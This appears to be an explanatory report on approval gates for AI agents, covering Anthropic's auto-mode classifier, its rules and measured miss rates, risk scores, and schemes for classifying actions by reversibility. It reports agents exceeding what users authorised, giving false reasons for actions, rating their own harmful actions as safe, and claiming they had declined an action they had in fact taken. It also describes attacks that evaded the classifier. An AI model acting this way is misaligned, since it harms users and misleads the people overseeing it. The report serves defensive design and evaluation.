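In the first step, auto mode suspends the broad rules many users have written, since these would let almost anything bypass the classifier. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. But even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

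The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first blocks the call, and the model then reasons through the same call before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through a larger number of dangerous actions.

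The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect rather than the wording of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script does. A chain of commands counts as one action. The classifier then compares the action with a list of rules in ordinary English. By late 2026, the list covered more than forty kinds of action, such as deploying to production, switching off a safety check or deleting cloud storage in bulk.

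The rules differ in what can override them. A hard deny rule always blocks the action. The built-in hard deny rule covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A soft deny rule blocks an action unless it falls under a listed exception or the user has explicitly asked for that exact action. For example, a soft deny rule covers force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history, so the agent may do it if the user says "force-push this branch" but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". Each such request normally authorises one action.

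A hard deny has the same advantage as letting the worst dimension decide, because no number of reassuring features can offset it. A user can override a soft deny by asking for the action. A force-push is just as dangerous after the user has asked for it, but the user has now chosen to take the risk. OpenAI says the reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, can similarly approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user's authorisation is strong enough.

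The small firm could write rules like these for its own agent. It might permanently forbid sending the customer list to outsiders, and block deletions by date unless the manager names the cut-off date herself. These rules would be easier to explain to staff than a score of 28, but harder to adjust, since there is no threshold to raise or lower. If the check stops too many harmless actions, someone has to find the rule responsible and rewrite it. The classifier model also still has to judge whether a rule written in prose applies to a particular command.

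A developer's exception can override a soft deny set by the organisation. For a boundary that no employee should be able to cross, an administrator needs either a hard deny or a permission rule that blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

### Why the classifier ignores the agent's explanations

The classifier sees the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes everything the agent has written to the user, because the agent might give a persuasive but false reason for an action, such as that the user had already approved a deletion, and the classifier might believe it. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's tool calls, which protects the classifier from prompt injection.

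Anthropic chose to give its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after testing alternatives. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. It also can't use the output of an earlier command to determine whether a project is public or private.

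OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design, in which the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, although it rarely does. It could look up where the job number came from, but it also reads more text that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, but they don't say whether the agent's messages or the tool results were responsible. The better design probably depends on whether missing facts or misleading text causes more mistakes, and the two companies haven't published a direct comparison of these causes.

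### Irreversibility as part of the risk judgement

Each of these methods counts reversibility as part of risk to some degree. In AURA's example, reversibility is one of five dimensions, and in risk-aware gating, an irreversible effect is enough to make a tool high-risk. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 scale for grading harm in work sessions, the lowest grade is a fully reversible change to a scratch file and the highest is irreversible harm to a whole company, so a severity grade already includes a judgement about whether anyone can undo the damage.

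Auto mode relies on reversibility in several places. Edits inside the project skip the classifier partly because developers can review them through version control, which stores earlier versions of files. The classifier's rules block the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but allow it to delete the exact jobs it created during that session. They also block a forced deletion if the command doesn't show what it would delete. The agent can then retry with the exact location written out, so that the classifier can check what would be deleted.

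Before some commands run, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes and gives the result to the classifier, which would otherwise have to judge the command without this information. For example, "git reset --hard" returns a project's files to their last saved version. This loses nothing if the developer has saved everything, but otherwise it can destroy hours of work.

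## How accurate are risk judgements about agent actions?

A carefully designed risk score can still be wrong. Before relying on one, the small firm would want to know whether different scorers give the same action similar scores, whether actions with higher scores do more harm, and whether the threshold separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. These questions need separate tests. AURA's software, for example, reuses its saved score when an action comes up again, so the scores match even if the first one was wrong.

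### Do scorers agree?

The best evidence about human scorers comes from CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws that supplies the starting number in OWASP's formula. CVSS calculates a score from the values an analyst picks for eight properties of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. One of the eight properties, scope, records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. Participants split about 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw where the researchers examined it.

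Individual participants were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating. Each person gave four ratings, so this is roughly what would happen if one rating in four moved to a different band.

Wunder and colleagues found that errors in CVSS scoring had more to do with the scale itself, such as properties that people find hard to judge, than with the scorers' experience. Clearer questions may therefore help more than additional training. One participant entered an arbitrary value to get the low score that seemed right. Although 85% of participants called CVSS inconsistent, 80% considered it useful.

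OWASP's formula reduces the effect of this disagreement on the final score. In its example of the long-running assistant, a two-point difference in the CVSS rating would change the final score by only about 0.7. But that is because the formula gives so much weight to ten characteristics of the agent, which somebody also has to judge.

Scorers seem to agree more when a scale refers to effects they can observe. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded agents' actions under attack from 0 to 6. A harmful but reversible action that affects only the user is level 2, and an irreversible one is level 3. Level 4 reaches another person or shared data, level 5 gives someone new access, and level 6 is a chain of increasingly serious actions. Three models from different companies graded 188 records of agents' work, and each matched the level given by a fixed set of rules in 86% to 97%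 of cases. Half of the records contained no harm, which makes agreement easier, but the models still did far better than people did on scope.

However, all three models graded every level 6 chain as level 4, because they judged each chain by its worst single action and missed the escalation. Such chains were very rare in the test, but a firm that treated agreement between the models as proof of accuracy would not have found the error.

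*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test unrelated to the AURA score, compared models' safety judgements with people's. Three people judged whether each of 84 agent actions was safe, and they agreed with one another 89% of the time. A panel of five models matched the human verdict on 66 of the 84 actions (79%). When all five models agreed, they matched the human verdict 97% of the time. A firm could therefore ask several models and send the actions they disagree about to a person, though unanimous models sometimes all make the same mistake.

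### Do higher scores go with more harm?

Scorers can agree on a ranking that doesn't match how much harm the actions cause. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, permanently deleting all of a user's own files is level 3, while sending one stray email to an outsider is level 4.

Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known criticism of risk rankings. A risk matrix is a table that combines a grade for likelihood with a grade for severity. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%, because it gives very different risks the same grade. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

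For example, suppose the small firm's agent gets each kind of action wrong at most 10 times in 1,000, and each mistake costs at most $100,000. The firm considers the likelihood of a mistake high if it is above 5 in 1,000, and the loss high if it is above $50,000. An action is high risk if both are high, medium risk if only one is, and low risk if neither is.

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Grade |
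|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a batch of refunds | 6 in 1,000 | $15,000 | $90 | Medium |
| Delete old rows | 4 in 1,000 | $35,000 | $140 | Low |

The deletion gets the lower grade, although its expected loss is more than 50% higher. Errors like this become more common when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe mistakes are less likely. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a matrix can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. Agents' work probably often follows this pattern. For example, agents often produce badly worded drafts, which do little harm, but rarely send a false announcement to every customer, which would do much more.

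One of Cox's minimum requirements is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The matrix above meets this requirement, since a high-risk action always has an expected loss above $250 and a low-risk action always has one below $250. A medium-risk action could have an expected loss anywhere from almost nothing to $500. The firm could therefore trust the difference between high and low, but it would learn very little from a "medium" rating.

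One defence of risk matrices is that simple scoring models can outperform intuition if someone checks their predictions against what actually happens, as Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out. Defenders also say that matrices are quick to use and help a group discuss risks. That is a fair defence of a matrix in a meeting, but a weaker one for an automatic gate, which acts on the grade without any discussion.

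Few scores for agent actions have been checked against outcomes. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate AURA with a single case, the sign-up agent, which shows how to calculate a score but not whether high scores predict harm. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness of software changes, then looked at whether each change passed the project's tests. Given a random pair of one working change and one faulty change, the working one would have the higher rating about 99% of the time. So models can rank some actions very well. But tests give a clear result for code, and no comparable test exists for whether an email will embarrass the firm.

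### Separating dangerous actions from harmless ones

In March 2026, Anthropic published tests of auto mode's check on three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Real calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
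|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage blocked, so it can correct false alarms but cannot catch what the first stage missed. In these tests it reversed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also reversed about 11% of the correct blocks on overreaching actions, which added to the misses.

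Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose each false alarm costs the firm $2 of someone's time and each missed dangerous action costs $50,000. If 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 calls the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. It saves about $1,600, far less than the extra miss costs. But if only 1 call in 100,000 is dangerous, it prevents about 78,000 false alarms for each extra miss, saving about $156,000, which is more than the miss costs. In practice, most of auto mode's false alarms cost much less than $2, because the agent tries another way.

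In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the check treated this as permission for a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

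Better estimates of severity wouldn't prevent these misses, since the check had already identified the actions as dangerous. The small firm might prevent some of them by having staff state the limits of each task. "Delete customers with no order since December 2021" leaves less to interpret than "clear out the customers who have left".

Vague requests can make the check much less accurate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job", in settings where similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). Fifty-one of those 115 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. The agent could cancel a job by editing a list, because the test's lists of jobs and stored files were in the project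 folder.

The check reviewed the other actions and blocked 27 of 91 dangerous ones (30%) and 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%), so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. A firm whose staff give vague instructions about shared records should probably expect results between the two.

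A miss rate also means little without the false-alarm rate from the same test. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared seven ways of protecting agents built on GPT-4o, an older model. One method, Sentinel, missed only 5% of risky cases but flagged 90% of harmless ones. Progent and the paper's own method each flagged 37% of harmless cases, but Progent missed 47% of risky ones, while the paper's method missed only 4%.

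Counting how often a check blocks something doesn't measure either rate. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful. But a check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls would produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions made up of 26 harmless calls.

Anthropic has strengthened the check since March, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, tested it with attacks built to find its weaknesses. Apollo then retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on real work, because the attacks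 were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

### How much a test can settle

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the true rate is m, the rate measured in a sample of 52 has a standard error of √(m(1 − m)/52) and falls within 1.96 standard errors of m about 95% of the time. A result of nine in 52 (17.3%) is just within that range if m is 9.4%, which gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, or if m is 29.7%, which gives 6.3 points.

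Estimating the miss rate to within three percentage points either way would take about 600 cases. Anthropic had only 52, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice. The sample may also be biased, because it excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a check may tend to miss those too. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, because it was measured on 10,000 calls, which puts it between about 0.3% and 0.5%.

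The firm could instead let the agent act for a while and count the harm. Suppose it checks n actions and finds that none did any harm. If the true rate of harm were h, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − h)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−hn) when h is small. This chance falls to 5% when hn is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, the firm can conclude only that

**h < 3/n**

To show that harm occurs less than once in 100,000 actions, the firm would need about 300,000 actions without harm. At 100 actions a day, this would take more than eight years. For refunds alone, at ten a day, it would take 82 years. A single harmful action would raise the number needed to about 474,000. Someone must also check every action for harm. If the checks miss half of the harmful actions, the firm would need 600,000 actions rather than 300,000.

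The firm usually doesn't need to show that harm is this rare. Under the earlier rule for when to ask, a reviewer who costs $2 a request and catches 13.6% of mistakes is no longer worth paying for once a mistake is unlikely enough. The table shows that threshold for two irreversible mistakes.

| Loss if wrong | Asking stops being worth $2 below | Actions without harm needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
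| $100 | 1 error in 7 | About 20 |
| $50,000 | 1 error in 3,400 | About 10,000 |

A few weeks of checking might therefore justify letting the agent reply to individual customers without approval. The firm will never have 10,000 examples of announcements to the whole list, so it has to base that decision on something other than a clean record.

Repeating a test on the same scenario usually adds less evidence than testing a new one. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs made ten attempts to hijack an agent in each of 72 scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded when auto mode was on. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the true success rate would be about 0.4%. But if attempts at the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 trials, and the bound rises to about 4%.

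### Can the agent judge its own actions?

A firm could save the cost of a separate check if the agent recognised its own risky actions and stopped. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. Models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when they read a short description of what the agent did, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. When they read the full record of the agent's work, they recognised it 78% of the time on average. But when the models were put in the agent's place just before the risky step, they acted safely only 13% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 26%.

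The first two tests contained only risky cases, so a model that called everything risky would have passed both. The 98% may partly reflect a tendency to call actions risky. The behaviour in the third test is harder to dismiss, though the models were mostly from 2024. Adding safety guidance to the instructions raised the average rate of safe behaviour across eight models from 14% to 45%. Having the same model review each proposed action separately raised it to 69%. This suggests that the models could often recognise a risky action but didn't do so reliably while carrying out a task.

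Khullar and colleagues found a related bias in ten models, which tended to rate an action as less risky when it appeared to be their own. Each model rated the action either in a new conversation or straight after apparently taking it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. In the test of software changes, the share of pairs that models ranked correctly fell from 99% to 89% when they rated their own work in the same reply.

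Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. A firm can avoid much of the bias by running the check in a new conversation, although a checker built on the same model may still share some of the agent's other errors.

An agent also has to recognise when it shouldn't act at all. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one task and refuse or ask a question in the other, for example because two records contradict each other. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero, and random guessing would score at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. On average, models acted correctly in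 81% of the tasks where they should act, but held back in only 59% of those where they shouldn't.

Higher stakes didn't make the models more careful. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined. These results give firms little reason to expect an agent to pause before irreversible steps.

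Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,249 situations, each stopping just before a decision. The leading models chose an unsafe action 5% to 7% of the time when there was a safe way to do what the user had asked, and 27% to 40% of the time when there was no safe way and the agent therefore needed to refuse, ask or suggest something else.

The researchers also changed one feature of a situation at a time. When they removed the review before an action, models behaved unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases (52%) where they had originally behaved safely. Some cases would probably change on any retest, but only 14 of 78 (18%) became unsafe when the action affected more people. In one example, models that had hesitated to share customer data outside the company went ahead once the user had approved it in advance and was no longer available. If newer models behave in the same way, removing human approval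 may also make an agent act less cautiously.

Newer models are better at checking before they act, but only if the output from their tools shows a reason to check. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. They varied whether one or two reservations matched the name, and how much the search tool revealed about the second. When two matched, the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking.

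| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search results showed a count of two, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6) always looked up the second reservation and then never cancelled either one. When nothing pointed to a second reservation, they cancelled the one they had found. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in that position, because an agent whose searches return the same results whether there is one match or two must act equally often in both cases. Telling the agent to be more careful makes it act less often when there are two matches, but also when there is only one.

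They then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated online shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers also tried a search that returned no account until the customer gave a matching street address. When customers knew the address and gave it truthfully, this prevented every change to the wrong account, and the earlier agents completed as many tasks as they had when only one customer had the name. For the small firm's refunds, a search like this would probably prevent more mistakes than a better risk score, because a €40 refund looks equally safe whichever Maria Jensen receives it.

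## How is an action classified as reversible or irreversible?

The firm judges whether an action is reversible by assuming that a mistake has already happened, such as a refund to the wrong Maria Jensen, and working out whether anyone could correct it.

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that works out sequences of actions towards a goal, have given this idea an exact form. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state of the world as a set of facts, each either true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and it makes some facts true and others false. It is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to exactly the earlier state. It is *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence works wherever the action started. Write a[s] for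 the state that action a produces from state s. Then a is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if there is a single sequence π such that

**π[a[s]] = s, for every state s in S where a can run**

Whether an action is uniformly reversible depends on the choice of S. Suppose the small firm's database marks customers who have opted out of emails, and the agent has one tool that adds the mark and another that removes it. If the agent marks a customer who had not opted out, removing the mark restores the old state. If the customer had already opted out, adding the mark changes nothing, and removing it would sign the customer up for emails they had refused. Both cases end with the same mark, so nobody can tell from the database alone whether to remove it. Adding the mark is therefore uniformly reversible over the customers who had not opted out, but not over all customers. A record of the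 earlier state would resolve both cases.

Deciding whether an action is reversible is hard even in this simplified world. Finding a reasonably short undo sequence that works from every state is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. A real firm also doesn't have a complete list of facts to search through. Practical systems therefore rely on someone to declare in advance how to undo each tool's effects.

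### Restoring the old state or making up for it

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a paper on database systems, sorts actions into three kinds: those that nobody needs to undo, such as writing a temporary file; ordinary database updates, which the system must be able to undo; and "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which it cannot undo. To make an update undoable, the system has to save a record as it acts, but such a record cannot reverse a real action.

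Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with jobs that last for hours or days, during which a database can't keep everyone else waiting. A saga splits such a job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pairs the steps with compensations, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job stops after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

**T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁**

A compensation undoes a step's intended effect without necessarily restoring the old data. For example, to undo a flight booking, it subtracts one from the number of bookings instead of restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked seats since. Garcia-Molina and Salem also count as compensations a second letter explaining a mistaken first one and a request to the bank to stop a cheque. They doubt that anything could compensate for firing a missile.

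Firms have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate compensation, and until they do, calling an action "compensable" means little. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns goods. The shop may offer store credit or a full refund. It also has to decide whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered because of the sale, and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list.

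Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, took up reversibility later. Waghmare and Sufi trace two strands of this work. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained agents to reset their surroundings, so that they could avoid states they might not be able to leave. Krakovna and colleagues penalised agents for changing which states they could still reach, using a measure called relative reachability. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a third approach, in which a neural network learns to put shuffled pairs of events in order. A glass is always on the table before it lies broken on the floor, so the network can predict the order with high confidence, and the software treats the fall as irreversible. A rubber ball bounces back up, so either order is equally likely and the software treats its fall as reversible. This method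 needs no human labels, but it needs records in which people undo things. A firm's logs might contain thousands of edits to drafts and hardly any reversals, which would make editing look irreversible merely because people had rarely wanted to undo it.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi's classification, published in November 2026, applies to tool calls. Each class has a suggested policy.

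| Class | What recovery would take | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| **R0: no effect** | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| **R1: restorable** | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| **R2: compensable** | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or act within a budget that someone has approved |
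| **R3: hard to recover** | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| **R4: irreversible** | Nothing would work | Never act alone |

R3 also covers any change to access rights, passwords, the availability of a service or the physical world. A person can still authorise an R4 action, so the agent has to wait for a person under both R3 and R4. The software that accompanies the paper uses a simpler rule than the table, by default requesting approval for R2 and above and leaving R0 and R1 to the firm's existing rules. For a firm that uses these defaults, the boundary between R1 and R2 matters most.

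To qualify as R1, an action has to meet three conditions:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the small firm makes a backup every night, but only an outside contractor can restore it. Deleting customers is then R3, because the agent can't restore the earlier state even if it is on record. The firm could move the deletion to R1 by letting the agent restore backups itself. But that would give the agent another powerful tool, because restoring an old backup overwrites everything that has changed since.

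A tool's inputs can also affect the class. Each tool starts with the class of the most serious thing it can do, and the firm can write rules that lower the class for narrowly defined inputs. A call the rules don't cover keeps the tool's original class. Waghmare and Sufi warn against rules that lower the class just because an input contains no dangerous words. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes it. If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines its class, so harmless effects can't offset it, unlike in AURA's average.

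Waghmare and Sufi have drafted labels for 536 tools. About 62% are R0, and 6% are R1. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are R4. If these labels are roughly right, a firm can leave few of the tools that do more than read unsupervised unless it first changes how they work.

### Sent messages and unknown tools

People who have read a public message still know what it said after the sender deletes it, and they may have copied it, forwarded it or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete it later. A firm can lower the class of other actions by documenting a reason, but it can't do this for a disclosure.

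*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead classes a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. The more sensible view depends on the mistake. A correction more or less repairs an email that gave the wrong opening hours, but it does nothing for a customer whose home address went to a stranger. An approval gate applies before anyone knows what the mistake is, so most firms should probably start with the stricter class, even though every reply to a customer then needs approval.

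Many actions also notify someone, as when a change to a shared document sends an email to everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi classify such actions by the change itself and ignore the notification. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance, since a reviewer who counted every notification would put many more actions in R4.

An agent can also disclose data in two steps, by reading a customer's record, which is R0, and then putting what it read into a web request. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore tracks whether the agent has read data during the session. Once the agent has, the software classifies any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

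A tool that nobody has classified is R4 too. If the tool turns out to be harmless, this default costs the firm an unnecessary question, whereas wrongly treating a tool as harmless could cost it something it can't get back. The firm can avoid some of these questions by using information from the tool's maker. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, makers can declare whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi convert these declarations as follows:

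- A tool that only reads is R0.
- Any other tool that reaches outside systems is R4.
- A tool that stays inside the firm's systems is R3 if it may destroy data and R1 if it doesn't.

No combination of the declarations produces R2, because they don't cover compensation. The firm should use the declarations only if it trusts the tool's maker, since anyone can label a destructive tool "read-only".

### POLAR's search for a way back

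*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. Someone who knows the business first records how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five types of relation. Most of the examples below come from the airline tools used to test the method.

| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool is an exact inverse | Putting an order on hold and releasing it | w |
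| The tool can undo its own effect while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates, at a loss | Changing a flight and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | Sending an email | 0 |

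Here w is the person's confidence in the relation, up to 1, and "loss" measures what the compensation fails to recover, such as a fee, on a scale from 0 to just under 1. The airline tools have no exact inverses. Even rebooking a cancelled flight counts as compensation, because it produces a new reservation number.

Before each call that would change something, the software goes through four steps:

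1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls already made, without relying on the model's own account of events.
2. It works through the proposed actions from last to first and looks for a recorded way to undo each one, checking any conditions against the current state.
3. It gives each complete undo sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. If no sequence scores at least 0.80, it refuses the call and reports which step was responsible.

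A firm could also have the software ask the user to confirm the action, or only log the result.

Suppose the small firm lets its agent change courier bookings, and the agent proposes to put an order on hold and move the courier to another day. The hold has an exact inverse with a weight of 0.95. The firm can reverse the courier change for a fee. With a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, that step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The sequence takes the lower of the two scores, 0.72, so the software rejects it. If the agent adds an email to the customer about the new date, the email scores 0 and so does the sequence.

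These scores have a useful interpretation in terms of the earlier rule for when to ask. That rule put the expected damage from a wrong action at (1 − r)L + rk. If w is r, the chance that the undo works, and the loss is its cost k as a share of the full loss L, the damage simplifies to

**(1 − score) × L**

A score of 0.72 would then mean that the firm should expect to lose 28% of L when the action is wrong, and the 0.80 threshold would allow an expected loss of up to 20% of L. That is $20 if L is $100 but $10,000 if L is $50,000, and the same threshold applies to both. This interpretation also requires tested success rates, whereas Kang and colleagues' weights reflect someone's confidence in a label.

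Scoring a sequence by its lowest-scoring step prevents safe steps from offsetting a dangerous one, but it ignores how losses add up. If the agent moves ten couriers and each move scores 0.81, the sequence also scores 0.81 and passes, although undoing it would cost ten fees. The software calculates the total loss but uses it only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

Missing information is a more serious problem. If the person who records the relations knows that the firm can rebook a cancelled courier, but not that cancelling also sends the customer a text message, the software will find a way to undo the cancellation and allow it, even though the message can't be unsent. Waghmare and Sufi's R4 default wouldn't help, because it covers only unknown tools, and the cancellation tool is known. Kang and colleagues describe an undo sequence as a hypothesis that people can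 inspect, not as proof that recovery will work.

### Changing the tool to change the class

A firm can lower an action's initial class, most directly through prior-state capture, which means saving whatever the action is about to change. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the firm must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The software confirms that the copy exists before the action runs, and if saving fails, the action keeps its original class. The lower class is justified only for what the copy contains. Restoring a saved file, for example, doesn't reverse a payment or message that editing the file triggered.

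With soft deletion, the tool marks rows as deleted and hides them instead of removing them. Undoing the deletion means removing the marks, but as with the email opt-outs, some rows may already carry a mark from an earlier deletion. Removing every mark would bring those customers back too, so the tool needs to record which rows each call marked. Soft deletion also leaves the data in place, so it isn't enough when a customer asks the firm to erase their details, and someone still has to approve a permanent deletion at some point.

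Staged sending splits sending an email into two calls, one that queues the message and one that releases it. Queuing is R1, because no outsider has seen the message and the agent can remove it. Releasing is still R4, but the agent can do all the preparation alone and leave only the release decision to the manager. If the queue instead releases messages automatically after an hour, queuing is R4 because it leads to a disclosure, even though the manager has an hour to stop it.

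Some outside services offer a similar arrangement for bookings. The documentation of Restate, a platform for running multi-step programs, describes services that reserve something and then wait for the customer to confirm or cancel, usually cancelling automatically after a time limit. If the manager is away, an unconfirmed hotel reservation lapses, whereas an email on a timer is still sent. Letting the action lapse is safer when a mistake would be serious, but someone then has to approve every action that should go ahead.

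Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, build the undo into the tool itself. CoAgent coordinates several agents that work on the same system at once, and it sometimes has to undo one agent's change because another agent's change should have come first. Its tools have three parts:

- **Prepare** saves everything that an undo would need.
- **Execute** makes the change.
- **Reverse** restores the earlier state.

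For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the structure and all the rows, because they could not be rebuilt from anything left after the deletion. Lyu and colleagues accept that some tools, such as those that send external email or make payments, cannot have a reverse part. CoAgent delays calls to these tools until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished. It deletes the saved copies once an agent's session is complete, which is fine for coordination but too early for a manager who discovers a wrong cut-off date the following week.

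### What a better model can't fix

Zhai and colleagues argue that improving the model doesn't make irreversible actions less damaging. They consider a user who changes their mind after an agent has already done something that conflicts with the new instructions. If the action changed nothing, the agent can abandon it without further work. If it is reversible, the agent only has to do the work of undoing it. A compensable action can be made up for, but with some unavoidable loss. An irreversible action, such as sending an email, makes it impossible to follow the new instructions in full. The only remedy is to change the tools or the order of work, for example by adding ways to compensate, making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until last.

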